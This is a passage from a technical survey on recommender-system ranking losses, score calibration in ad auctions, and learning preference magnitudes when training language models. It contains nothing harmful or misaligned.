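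Another problem is that people choose what to watch and rate. The Netflix data contains ratings for only about 1.2% of the possible pairs of users and films, and people usually don't rate films they expect to hate. If 20 railway enthusiasts give a documentary about steam engines five stars, a model may predict a high rating for everybody. The mistake barely affects RMSE, because the people who would be bored never rate the film. But the service still has to rank the documentary for them, and may put it at the top.

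This helps explain why the two odd methods did so well. Setting missing ratings to zero is a poor way to predict stars, but it makes PureSVD learn which films people choose to watch as well as how they rate them. NNCosNgbr is based on a standard neighbourhood method, which predicts a rating by averaging the user's ratings of similar films. It leaves out the division, so a film's score is a sum instead of an average. Suppose film X resembles one film that the user rated 1 star above expectation, and film Y equally resembles ten films that the user rated 0.8 above. X has the higher average, 1 to 0.8, but Y has the higher sum, 8 to 1. Y is the safer recommendation because far more evidence supports it.

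### Bayesian personalised ranking

Many services have no ratings, only implicit feedback such as purchases, clicks and views. In *BPR*, first presented in 2009, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) proposed learning a ranking directly from such data. The usual approach at the time labelled every chosen item 1 and every other item 0, and trained a model to predict the labels. Rendle and colleagues objected that the system must later rank the items labelled 0, and a model that fit the labels exactly could not rank them because it would give them all a score of 0.

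Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) instead builds comparisons. For every user u, each chosen item i paired with each unchosen item j becomes a training example in which u prefers i to j. If s(u, i) is the score, the probability of this preference follows the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference s(u, i) − s(u, j), with a separate set of utilities for each user. The method treats the comparisons as independent and multiplies their probabilities. It also assumes in advance that the model's parameters θ are probably close to zero, following a normal distribution. Taking the logarithm of the product gives the quantity to maximise:

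Σ log Pr(u prefers i to j) − λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all the constructed comparisons, and λ sets how strongly the method discourages large parameters. Without the second term, the objective is the logistic loss that developers use to train reward models, with the sign reversed. The data differ, because nobody actually compared i with j.

One of the paper's datasets, from an online shop, had 10,000 users, 4,000 items and 426,612 purchases, which gives about 1.7 billion comparisons, so the algorithm draws comparisons at random and adjusts the scores after each one. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.73 if the chosen item's score trails by 1 and 0.007 if it leads by 5.

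Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on the shop data and on a Netflix sample with the star ratings removed. They hid one choice per user and measured how often it outranked an item the user had not chosen, a share known as the area under the curve (AUC). Their models used matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers and multiplies the lists to get a score. On Netflix, BPR with 8 numbers per list did about as well as a weighted version of the 0-and-1 approach with 128. The comparison favours BPR somewhat, because BPR is trained to maximise something very close to AUC.

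The argument against 0-and-1 labels partly applies to BPR too. BPR's data contain no comparison between two unchosen items, so a model that memorised the comparisons could give all unchosen items the same score. Both methods depend on similarities between users and items to rank the unchosen items.

With enough data, training on pairs of items with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) and training on labels one at a time should produce the same order. Suppose many users have the same tastes, each chooses item i with probability p(i), and choices of different items are independent. The comparison "i over j" then occurs with probability p(i)(1 − p(j)), and the reverse with probability p(j)(1 − p(i)). The BPR scores that fit these frequencies are the log-odds of being chosen, log(p/(1 − p)), plus any constant for each user. A model trained on the labels one at a time learns p or its log-odds,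 which rank the items identically. Because of the constant, BPR scores are not calibrated click probabilities, but the constant doesn't change the order of a user's items.

### Unchosen does not mean disliked

A user who has not bought an item may dislike it, may never have seen it, or may buy it next week. *Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which every user sees every item and decides based only on preference. A model trained with a standard loss would then learn what people like, but on real data it learns a mixture of preference and exposure.

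Suppose a service shows film A to 80% of users, half of whom choose it, and film B to only 10%, of whom 90% choose it. Overall, 40% of users choose A and 9% choose B. BPR therefore scores A higher, predicting that A beats B in 87% of comparisons, although people who know both films would probably choose B. Training on single labels has the same problem. If the service then shows A to more people, the next round of data will favour A further.

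One remedy, inverse propensity scoring, divides each choice by the probability that the user saw the item. This gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for B, which is the right order. But the service has to estimate those probabilities, and small ones make the weighted data noisy. If only one user in a thousand sees a film, a single accidental click counts as a thousand. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind correct losses computed on single items or pairs, and proposes correcting one computed over the whole catalogue instead.

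### Single items, pairs or whole lists?

A pointwise loss fits each item's label separately, a pairwise loss compares two items, and a listwise loss is computed over all the items together. Listwise losses are supposed to match top-N recommendation better than pairwise ones, since a pairwise loss such as BPR's weights every pair equally.

A model with a higher AUC can still put fewer relevant items near the top of the list. For example, with 1,000 irrelevant items and two relevant ones, there are 2,000 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant item. A model that ranks the relevant items 1st and 502nd puts 500 of these pairs in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.75. A model that ranks them 101st and 102nd gets only 200 pairs wrong, so its AUC is 0.90. However, a user who looks at only the first 100 items would see a relevant item from the first model and none from the second.

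*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) analyses mathematically how badly a model can do on one measure when it is almost perfect on another. A ranking is optimal for AUC exactly when it is optimal for NDCG. When a ranking is not optimal, a good NDCG still guarantees a good AUC, but a good AUC guarantees much less about NDCG. High classification accuracy guarantees neither a good AUC nor a good NDCG, because it ignores the order of items on the same side of the threshold.

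The most common listwise loss uses the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

q(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

The softmax loss is −log q(i) for each chosen item i, where q(i) is the item's softmax probability. When only one item is relevant, this loss is closely connected to NDCG. If s(i) is the item's score, the softmax denominator includes exp(s(i)) for i itself and at least that much for each item ranked above it, so q(i) can't exceed 1 divided by i's rank. An item with a probability of 0.25 must be in the top four, which gives an NDCG of at least 0.43. Training also lowers the score of each unchosen item in proportion to its softmax probability, so items near the top are pushed down most. BPR instead draws unchosen items at random. If 20 of 10,000 items wrongly outrank the chosen one, BPR picks one of them only about once in 500 draws.

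Tuning can matter more than the type of loss. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii and P, 2024) found that some public implementations of BPR deviated from the original paper and performed up to 50% worse. With careful tuning, BPR came close to the best methods, and on a large dataset of songs it beat Mult-VAE, a neural network trained with a softmax loss, by 10% in NDCG at 100.

Pointwise losses also do well when developers tune them. Anelli and colleagues tuned ten algorithms on three datasets under identical conditions. No algorithm was consistently best, and neither of the two neural networks came first on any accuracy measure. Linear models, which fit 0-and-1 labels by regression, and traditional matrix factorisation were among the methods that did consistently well. However, the largest dataset had only 571,531 interactions, and neural networks might do better on larger ones.

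The weights are an important part of this tuning. A missing purchase is weaker evidence than a purchase, so weighted matrix factorisation gives errors on unchosen items a smaller weight. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, explain why a squared loss can then rank well. When all n scores are close to zero, the softmax loss for item i is approximately

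log n − s(i) + mean + variance/2

where the mean and variance are taken over all the scores. This is a quadratic function, so a suitably weighted squared loss can imitate the softmax. The squared losses that the paper derives from an expansion of this kind ranked items as well as the softmax or better, and trained much faster. The paper even classes the softmax itself as pointwise, because its loss is a sum over chosen items, so the three labels are less distinct than they sound.

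### When the best list is not the top items

All these methods score each item and sort by score, which assumes that an item is equally valuable whatever else is on the list. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a viewer wants a thriller and a 40% chance that they want a comedy, and they will like any film of the kind they want. Every thriller scores 0.6 and every comedy 0.4, so the top three are all thrillers. The chance that this list contains a film the viewer likes is 60%. Replacing one thriller with a comedy raises it to 100%.

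Sorting is still right if the utility of a list is the sum of the utilities of its items. On average, the viewer likes 1.8 of the three thrillers but only 1.6 of the films in the mixed list. Sorting by the probability of relevance also gives the highest expected total when earlier positions count for more, as in DCG. A model trained perfectly for DCG would therefore still show three thrillers.

Castells and Jannach describe the alternative, a utility function that takes a user and a whole ordered list. *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling* (Boroomand and Wright, 2025) applies similar functions to unordered sets, called menus. For films, the utility of a menu depends only on the item the user likes most, because people usually pick one. For university admissions, the utility is how many of the k best applicants are on the menu. Because this is a sum over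 applicants, the menu can be chosen by sorting them by their probability of being among the k best.

Boroomand and Wright learn users' preferences by asking them to compare pairs of items, and cite research in which such judgements were about 20% more stable over time than ratings. To choose a question, their method updates the model on each possible answer and calculates how much better the new best menu, or set of items to show, would be than the old one. It then weights the two improvements by the probabilities of the answers. Suppose a viewer wants either a thriller or a comedy, and the more likely choice has a 60% chance of being right. If the service can show only one film, asking which genre the viewer wants raises the chance of success from 60% to 100%. If it can show two, it should show one of each, and asking does not help, however uncertain the viewer's mood is. Boroomand and Wright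 report more accurate recommendations from less data in a film task and an admissions task. However, the method takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 films give almost 500,000 possible questions, each with two answers to evaluate.

Finding the best list is also hard, because 10,000 films make about 10⁴⁰ ordered lists of ten. A common shortcut is to add one item at a time, choosing whichever improves the list most. If each item adds less value the more the list already contains, this greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible utility. The guarantee fails when items complement one another. A games console and a game for it may each be worthless alone, so adding either one first doesn't improve the list, and the greedy method can miss the pair.

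An item's value can also depend on what the user compares it with. A £120 hotel seems cheaper beside £200 hotels than beside £80 ones. *Learning to Comparison-Shop* (2025) notes that even models trained with listwise losses usually score each item separately in use, although the surrounding items influence what people choose. Many newer systems use attention, a neural network component that lets each item's score depend on the other candidates.

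## When does a recommender need accurate values as well as the right order?

A recommender needs accurate values when it combines its scores with other numbers. Advertising is the standard case. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) describes a search engine that multiplies each advertiser's bid, the most the advertiser will pay for a click, by the predicted chance of a click, and shows the ad with the highest product. Inaccurate predictions can make the wrong ad win even when they put the ads' click rates in the right order.

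| | Ad X | Ad Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2 | $1 |
| True click rate | 1% | 3% |
| True value of 1,000 showings | $20 | $30 |
| Predicted click rate | 1% | 1.6% |
| Predicted value of 1,000 showings | $20 | $16 |

Y should be shown whenever its click rate is more than twice X's. Its true rate is three times X's, but the model predicts only 1.6 times, so X is shown instead and every thousand showings produce $10 less value. A model that predicted 0.5% for X and 1.5% for Y would be further from the truth on both ads but would still pick Y, because the ratio is right.

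### Prices, thresholds and sums

Predicted click rates also affect prices. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. This price is the runner-up's bid times its click rate, divided by the winner's click rate. With the true rates, Y pays $2 × 1% / 3%, or 67 cents. If the model predicts 2.4% for Y, Y still wins but pays 83 cents.

Halving every prediction changes neither the winner nor the price, but it matters when the scores are compared with a number from outside the model. Suppose the search engine shows an ad only if its expected value exceeds a cost of 2 cents per showing. Y is worth 3 cents, but the halved prediction is 1.5 cents, so the search engine never shows it. Scaling every prediction also matters to companies that bid for advertising space on behalf of many advertisers. Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) explain in *Calibration Matters*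 that such a company bids according to its own predictions, so overestimates lead it to bid too much and may lead it to overcharge its advertisers.

The music service Spotify uses a formula in which both problems can arise. According to Verma, Chen and Mei (2025), in *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify*, the bid for an ad in a campaign that aims for clicks is, apart from rounding, the smaller of the advertiser's maximum and

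maximum / (1 + p) × predicted click rate / recent average click rate

where p slows down spending and the average covers the ad's last 24 hours. If the maximum is $10 and p is 0.25, an ad with an average chance of a click bids $8, and one with a chance 1.5 times the average bids the full $10. If the model doubled all its predictions, both would bid $10, and the auction could no longer tell them apart.

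Other services add up scores from several models. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, sorts search results by a score that combines predictions of whether the user will click on a video and whether they will watch it long enough. If one prediction is on the wrong scale, it gets too much or too little weight in the total.

For all these uses, engineers want calibrated predictions, meaning that of all the showings with a predicted click rate of 3%, about 3% lead to a click. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed click rate across groups of showings with similar predictions. A calibrated model can still rank items badly. If a service shows X and Y equally often, a model that predicts 2% for both is perfectly calibrated, but the auction picks X because X has the higher bid.

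### Why ranking losses lose the scale

Ranking losses usually do not determine the absolute level of the scores. The pairwise logistic loss depends only on differences between scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax loss either. The constant can differ between search queries without affecting either loss.

The click rates of X and Y, 1% and 3%, correspond to log-odds of about −4.6 and −3.5. Adding 5 to both leaves the two losses unchanged, but the new scores convert back to probabilities of 60% and 82%. Y's rate is now only 1.4 times X's, so X would win the auction.

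In practice, a model can rank items well and still predict very inaccurate probabilities. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) tested models on public search data and measured log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. A model trained with the softmax loss alone ranked well on two of three datasets, but its log losses across the three ranged from 16 to 61, whereas predicting 50% for everything gives 0.69.

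### Training for order and values together

A recommender can be trained for both order and accurate values by minimizing a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a regression loss. For yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, the regression loss is the log loss, which is lowest when each predicted probability equals the true one, P(i). The score s(i) is then the log-odds, log(P(i)/(1 − P(i))). If the ranking loss is the softmax loss, it is lowest when s(i) is log P(i) plus any constant that is the same for every item. The two losses are therefore minimized by different gaps between scores.

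The log loss and the softmax loss hardly conflict when clicks are rare, but they conflict more when clicks are common. For two items with click rates of 1% and 3%, the log loss is minimized when their scores differ by 1.12, and the softmax loss when they differ by 1.10. For click rates of 50% and 90%, the differences are 2.20 and 0.59.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues remove the conflict by replacing the exponential in the softmax with the logistic function σ, which converts a score into a probability. If y(i) is 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise, their ranking loss for a query with C relevant items is

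−(1/C) Σ y(i) log( σ(s(i)) / Σ σ(s(j)) )

The ranking loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the true ones, so by itself it fixes only the ratios between predictions. The regression loss fixes their level, and correct probabilities minimise both losses at once.

The table shows results for two of the public datasets. Higher NDCG means a better ranking, and lower log loss means more accurate probabilities.

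| Training loss | Web30K, NDCG at 10 | Web30K, log loss | Yahoo, NDCG at 10 | Yahoo, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.685 | 0.430 |
| Softmax | 0.458 | 23.8 | 0.699 | 16.0 |
| Regression and softmax | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.701 | 0.463 |
| Regression and compatible ranking loss | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.419 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from simply combining two losses. The compatible loss mainly improves the probabilities. Compared with the softmax combination, it lowered the log loss by 9% on Yahoo, where 78% of the documents are relevant, but by only 1% on the third dataset, Istella, where 4% are. This fits the calculation above, in which the conflict almost disappears when positive outcomes are rare.

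The researchers also tested both combinations on YouTube's search engine, which had used regression alone. In offline tests, adding the softmax loss improved NDCG at 10 by 0.15% but worsened the click predictions on both measures. Adding the compatible loss improved NDCG at 10 by 0.13%, and the click predictions got better on one measure and very slightly worse on the other. In a live test with millions of users, the compatible loss raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

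*A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a pairwise ranking loss conflicts with regression, but its proof that the two losses have different optima contains a mistake. The proof treats σ(s(1) − s(2)) as an estimate of how often item 1 gets a click and item 2 doesn't, out of all cases. The pairwise loss skips cases in which both items or neither get a click, so σ(s(1) − s(2)) should match the frequency among the remaining cases. If clicks on different items are independent, scores equal to the log-odds of a click then minimise both losses, as in the calculation for BPR in the previous section. The losses can still conflict when training a real model, because no model fits the data perfectly and the two losses weight its errors differently. The paper proposes adding a calibration module after the ranking module and training the two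 together, with the ranking loss applied to the scores that enter the calibration module and the calibration loss to the probabilities that come out. Kuaishou uses this design in its video search.

### Correcting the scores after training

Developers can also use data on what people clicked to convert scores into probabilities without changing the ranking model. Platt scaling fits σ(a·s + b) to the data, with one a and one b for all items. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. Neither reverses the order of two items. A cruder method, histogram binning, gives every item in a range of scores the same probability, and the resulting ties can make a ranking much worse. On one dataset from the online shop Taobao, it reduced the AUC from 0.63 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

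A single curve can't correct a different constant for every query, however. The calibration model also needs to know the context, such as the search phrase or the user's device. Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026), in *MLPlatt*, built such a model for Allegro, a Polish online marketplace that mixes ads with ordinary search results and needs click probabilities to place them. A small neural network takes the ranking score r and the context, but no features of the item, and outputs a click probability c. All the items in one list share the same context, so the list keeps its order if c always rises with r. To encourage this, the training loss includes a penalty:

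θ × average of max(0, −∂c/∂r)

With no penalty, the network changed the order in 2.2% of 100,000 lists. With the penalty at θ = 1, it changed the order in none, by a measure that ignores very small changes. But when the researchers removed the part of the network that summarises the context, the same penalty no longer preserved the rankings, and NDCG fell from 0.508 to 0.494.

The full network left NDCG unchanged and had a calibration error of 0.002 within each device type, compared with 0.028 for Platt scaling. Rankers trained with the regression-compatible loss had errors of about 0.038 on the same data and slightly worse rankings. The comparison gives the two-step method an advantage, because those rankers were not recalibrated with the context network. The regression-compatible rankers were often better at separating clicked from unclicked items across the whole dataset.

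### Why calibrating by group can reorder items

Increasing calibration curves preserve the order only among items that share the same curve. Suppose a model predicts a 4% click rate for an ad on a phone and 3% for an ad on a laptop. If phone users click half as often as predicted and the laptop predictions are accurate, calibrating by device changes these rates to 2% and 3%. The list on each device keeps its order, but the laptop ad now ranks above the phone ad. This matters to an advertiser with a fixed budget who must choose which one to pay for.

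In Allegro's results, NDCG, which compares items within a list, was the same with the context network as with Platt scaling. AUC, which here also compares items from different lists, rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with the context network. Reordering items across lists improved AUC because the ranking loss had not trained the original model to compare them.

If the curve also depends on features of the item, even a single user's list can change. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, use a neural network h that takes the features x and has only positive outputs. For an original prediction s, they compute

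U(s, x) = β + ∫ h(t, x) dt

where t runs from 0 to the log-odds of s, and β is a constant. A further step rescales U according to the features and turns it into a probability. Since h is positive, U rises with s, and the network can learn almost any smooth increasing curve. But the curve is increasing only for items with identical features, so "monotonic" does not mean that the method preserves the ranking.

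On data from the advertising company Avazu, the best method that used one calibration curve for all predictions reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.008 and left AUC at 0.741. The feature-based method reduced ECE to 0.003 and raised AUC to 0.752. When the researchers removed the features from the network that produces the curve, AUC returned to 0.741, so the feature-based calibrator is partly a second ranking model. It also learned from more recent data than the original model, which may explain some of its advantage.

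In a week-long test at Kuaishou, Bai, Zhang and colleagues calibrated three of the predictions that go into the combined score. Their method increased total watch time by 0.41% and the click-through rate by 0.17% compared with a version of isotonic regression. More accurate values and a better ordering of items by each prediction could both have contributed.

### Why winners tend to be overestimated

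As with best-of-N, choosing the highest predictions tends to select overestimates, even if the model has no overall bias. Fan and colleagues give the example of two ads that both have a true click rate of 50%. The model independently predicts 60% or 40% for each ad with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. But the system picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 60% three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 55%. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse.

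Overestimating click rates can also distort ad prices. *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* shows that, under certain assumptions, the overestimate is at least as large for the winner as for the runner-up. If two advertisers bid $1 and have equal true click rates, but the model predicts 2.4% for the winner and 2% for the runner-up, the winner pays 83 cents per click instead of $1.

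Fan and colleagues correct the overestimates by moving every score towards the average score:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × average score

To choose λ, they train the model twice and measure the variance of its scores between runs. Dividing this by the variance of the scores across ads gives an estimate of the share of the variation that is noise, and λ is 1 minus that share. In the example with two ads, all the variation is noise, so λ is 0 and both predictions become 50%. On a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, the model overestimated clicks by 3.2% among the 2% of ads with the highest predictions. After the correction, it underestimated them by 0.4%, which is within the margin of error.

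If λ is above 0, the correction preserves the order of the click rates but may change the order of bid times click rate. Bringing the click rates closer together gives more weight to the bids, so a different ad may win.

### How selection can spoil a calibrated score

The two-ad example is limited because its predictions are unbiased for each ad but not calibrated. Ads with a predicted rate of 60% get clicks only 50% of the time. If a score is calibrated and the system selects items by that score alone, it stays calibrated on the selected items. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that miscalibration arises when the selection also uses information that the score lacks.

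Suppose 1,000 ads each have a relevance score of 0.10, and 100 of them are relevant. A later filter keeps 200 ads, including 40 of the relevant ones. Now 20% of the remaining ads are relevant, so the score is half the true rate. If the filter had kept only 10 relevant ads among the 200, 5% would be relevant and the score would be double the true rate. The score can end up too low or too high, depending on which ads the filter tends to keep.

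In Microsoft's search advertising, filtering left the relevance scores too high for the ads that remained. A model estimates whether each ad is relevant to a search, and filters then remove some ads before the auction, which uses the scores both in a quality threshold and in ranking. Somani and colleagues checked the scores against relevance judgements, which, unlike clicks, are available even for ads that nobody sees. In two regions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the model produced the scores, but 7.8 and 8.1 points just before the auction.

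To find the cause, they split the average error after filtering into three parts: error already present before the filter, error from a changed mix of high and low scores, and error from keeping ads that were unusually relevant or irrelevant for their scores. In one region, the last part added 7.5 points of overestimation, which the other parts slightly offset, for a total of 7.3. In the other region, it accounted for 7.0 of 7.8 points. Recalibrating the model's original output could not have removed this error, because that output was already close to calibrated.

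The team instead fitted an isotonic curve to about 500,000 ads that had passed the filters and applied it just before the auction. In a 20-day live test in two regions, this reduced ECE at that stage by 60% and 71%. The number of searches that showed ads fell by 3% in one region and 9% in the other, mainly because irrelevant ads no longer passed the quality threshold. The click-through rate rose by 1% and 2%, quick returns from ads became less frequent, and revenue did not change significantly. This is unusually direct evidence that values matter, because the relevance model stayed the same and the new curve never reversed the order of any two relevance scores.

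### When recalibration changes the winners

Correcting the scores changes which ads are shown, and the new set of ads may need a different correction. McMahan and Muralidharan construct a case in which this process never converges. Two ads look identical to the model, so it predicts the same click rate for both. One has a bid of $4 and a true click rate of 70%, while the other has a bid of $2 and a true click rate of 10%. The search engine shows every ad whose bid times predicted click rate is at least $1.

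If the prediction is 70%, users see both ads and click 40% of the time on average, so the engineers lower the prediction to 40%. Users then see only the first ad and click on it 70% of the time, so the engineers raise the prediction again. No prediction that leads to ads being shown matches the average click rate of those ads.

The prediction of 40% is nevertheless better for the auction. After the $1 cost of showing an ad, the first ad is worth $1.80 per showing and the second loses 80 cents, so the search engine should show only the first. The most useful prediction in this case is not calibrated. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that some correction is both calibrated and best for the auction if, roughly, bids and queries contain no information about click rates beyond what is already in the model's prediction. In the example, the bids do contain such information, since people click more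 on the ad with the higher bid. A model that used this information could tell the ads apart and predict both rates correctly.

Microsoft's approach weakens this cycle by using relevance judgements from before the auction, including judgements of ads that go on to lose. But the filters and the model keep changing, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting the curve regularly.

### Evidence from LinkedIn and Spotify

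*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn, a professional networking site, added a calibration layer to the language model that ranks its search results. The layer uses the scores and the context to estimate the chance of a click, both overall and at each of 25 positions on the page. It moved the ratios of observed to predicted actions closer to 1. Taking position into account raised the AUC for clicks on job ads from 0.670 to 0.710. Some of this gain probably reflects people's habit of clicking near the top, which helps predict clicks but doesn't show which job is the better match.

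LinkedIn's people search combines predictions of several actions, but following or messaging somebody is so rare that the predictions for those actions were close to zero. The engineers retrained the predictors for rare actions using only searches in which the action occurred for at least one result. The scores for these actions rose fivefold on average, with no significant change in ranking quality. The higher scores are easier to combine with the others, but leaving out searches without the action probably pushed them above the true overall rates, so they still need calibration before they can be used as probabilities.

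At Spotify, people listen with the app in the background more than 70% of the time, and click rates are about ten times higher when the app is on screen. A single model for all ads learned mostly from audio ads and was poorly calibrated for video. Verma and colleagues replaced it with a model that has separate outputs for audio and video. They calibrated each output by dividing its log-odds by a fitted constant. This calibration could reorder audio ads relative to video ads, but Spotify keeps the two in separate lists.

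Calibration error fell by 59% for the main type of audio ad and by 55% for the main type of video ad. After the full launch, click-through rates rose by 14.5% for audio and 1.3% for video, and cost per click fell by 4.8% and 2.6%. The new model was also much better at distinguishing clicks from non-clicks, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

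## Can comparisons show which improvements matter most?

An advertising auction multiplies its predictions by bids, so the predicted values need to be accurate. Accurate values also matter when training a language model on many prompts, because a change that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another. To judge whether the change is worthwhile, a developer has to know how much each answer improves or worsens. Even a perfect ranking of the answers to each prompt doesn't contain this information.

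*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units of utility. Model B is better on the other two prompts, but only by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A is far more useful overall.

### The impossibility theorem

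Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model if it learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, where model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers could agree on which answers are better, but one might care more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons would be identical, so the algorithm would pick the same model for both, which would be the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because they would agree on those too.

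The theorem matters only if no available model gives the best answer to every prompt. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and a KL penalty discourages every change, so some trade-offs between prompts are likely. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may come from training noise rather than a real conflict between prompts.

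The proof also assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer, which rules out learning the gaps from how often they make mistakes.

The theorem also does not rule out every kind of ordinal data. Researchers could ask people whether they would rather correct one medical error or five spelling mistakes. The answers would still be comparisons, but they would show how much one improvement is worth relative to another, as choices between gambles do.

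### Why choice frequencies can misstate importance

Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model to infer the gaps in utility between answers from people's choices. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements win almost every comparison, so the model gives them about the same value. In practice, most pairs of answers are compared only once, so the data don't show how often people would prefer one answer to the other.

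The spelling example depends on people making fewer mistakes on some prompts than on others. Suppose the probability of choosing the better answer is a logistic function of the utility gap divided by the prompt's noise level. A gap of 0.5 with a noise level of 0.1 then gives the same probability, 99.3%, as a gap of 50 with a noise level of 10. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that, in a model with a separate noise level for each prompt, multiplying the noise level and all the gaps by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can determine the noise level if each label stands for a known utility gap and the prompt has at least two suitable comparisons.

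Important differences can also look small. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle error might win half its comparisons with a correct one, and the Bradley–Terry model would then treat the two as equally good.

Xing represents this by multiplying each true reward gap by an attention factor, which is low when people find the difference hard to notice. If the factor is the same for every pair, the fitted scores are the true rewards multiplied by a constant, so comparisons reveal relative importance. If the factor varies, even the order can be wrong. When people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences, B can get the highest fitted score even though A is better and most people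 prefer A, as in the earlier example where B won 99% of its comparisons with C. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not correct the error, because they can't separate reward from attention.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They hired five labellers and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of answers from a public chatbot arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. One of the high amounts was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a list of common data structures, and one of the low amounts was for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

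They then changed DPO to make the model learn to match the stated amounts, not just the choices. The clearest test compared pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which policy was better overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the labeller's preferred policy 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The same labeller gave both the payments and the overall verdict, so the result shows that one person's payments add up sensibly, but it doesn't test whether payments are comparable between people.

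In a simulation, an existing reward model provided the exact utility gaps between answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these gaps gained about 50% more true reward than one trained only on which answer was better. After 2,000 steps, it had reached a higher true reward than the other model did after 14,000. Human payments are much noisier than the simulated gaps, so the advantage is likely to be smaller in practice.

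The results with real payments were indeed more modest. The first four rows of the table show how often each trained model ranked two answers correctly. For the third and fourth rows, another language model classified the better answer as better in substance or in style. The Arena-Hard benchmark measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
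| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments shifted the model's successes towards the pairs that labellers cared about more, and away from style. But both models were close to chance on the full set of pairs, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. The accuracies were 50% and 65% with a tenth of the penalty, and both were 34%, worse than guessing, with two and a half times the penalty.

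Whitfill and Slocum also report that the model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than the model trained on choices with ordinary DPO. They take this as evidence that the Bradley–Terry model misses real differences in importance. However, they had scaled the payments to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry gaps. If the gaps predicted by ordinary DPO had that spread but were unrelated to the payments, replacing every prediction with zero would halve the squared error. A model could therefore achieve most of the reduction by predicting small gaps, without distinguishing important improvements from minor ones. A better test would check whether the predicted gaps rank the payments correctly.

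Their other statistical argument is that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors people make when comparing two answers. It allows the true gaps to vary across pairs in any way.

### Do payments measure utility?

The method assumes that an improvement worth $5 is five times as valuable as one worth $1. This is plausible for small amounts and a single person, but a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so if both would benefit equally from an answer, the rich person may offer more for it.

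Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation to make the labellers comparable. They rely on the rule that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, but they use a different number for each labeller. Suppose one labeller judges medical answers and offers between $10 and $100, while another judges poems and offers between 10 cents and $1. After the division, improving a poem counts as much as correcting medical advice. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would largely avoid this problem, but the division would still erase any real difference in how strongly two people care.

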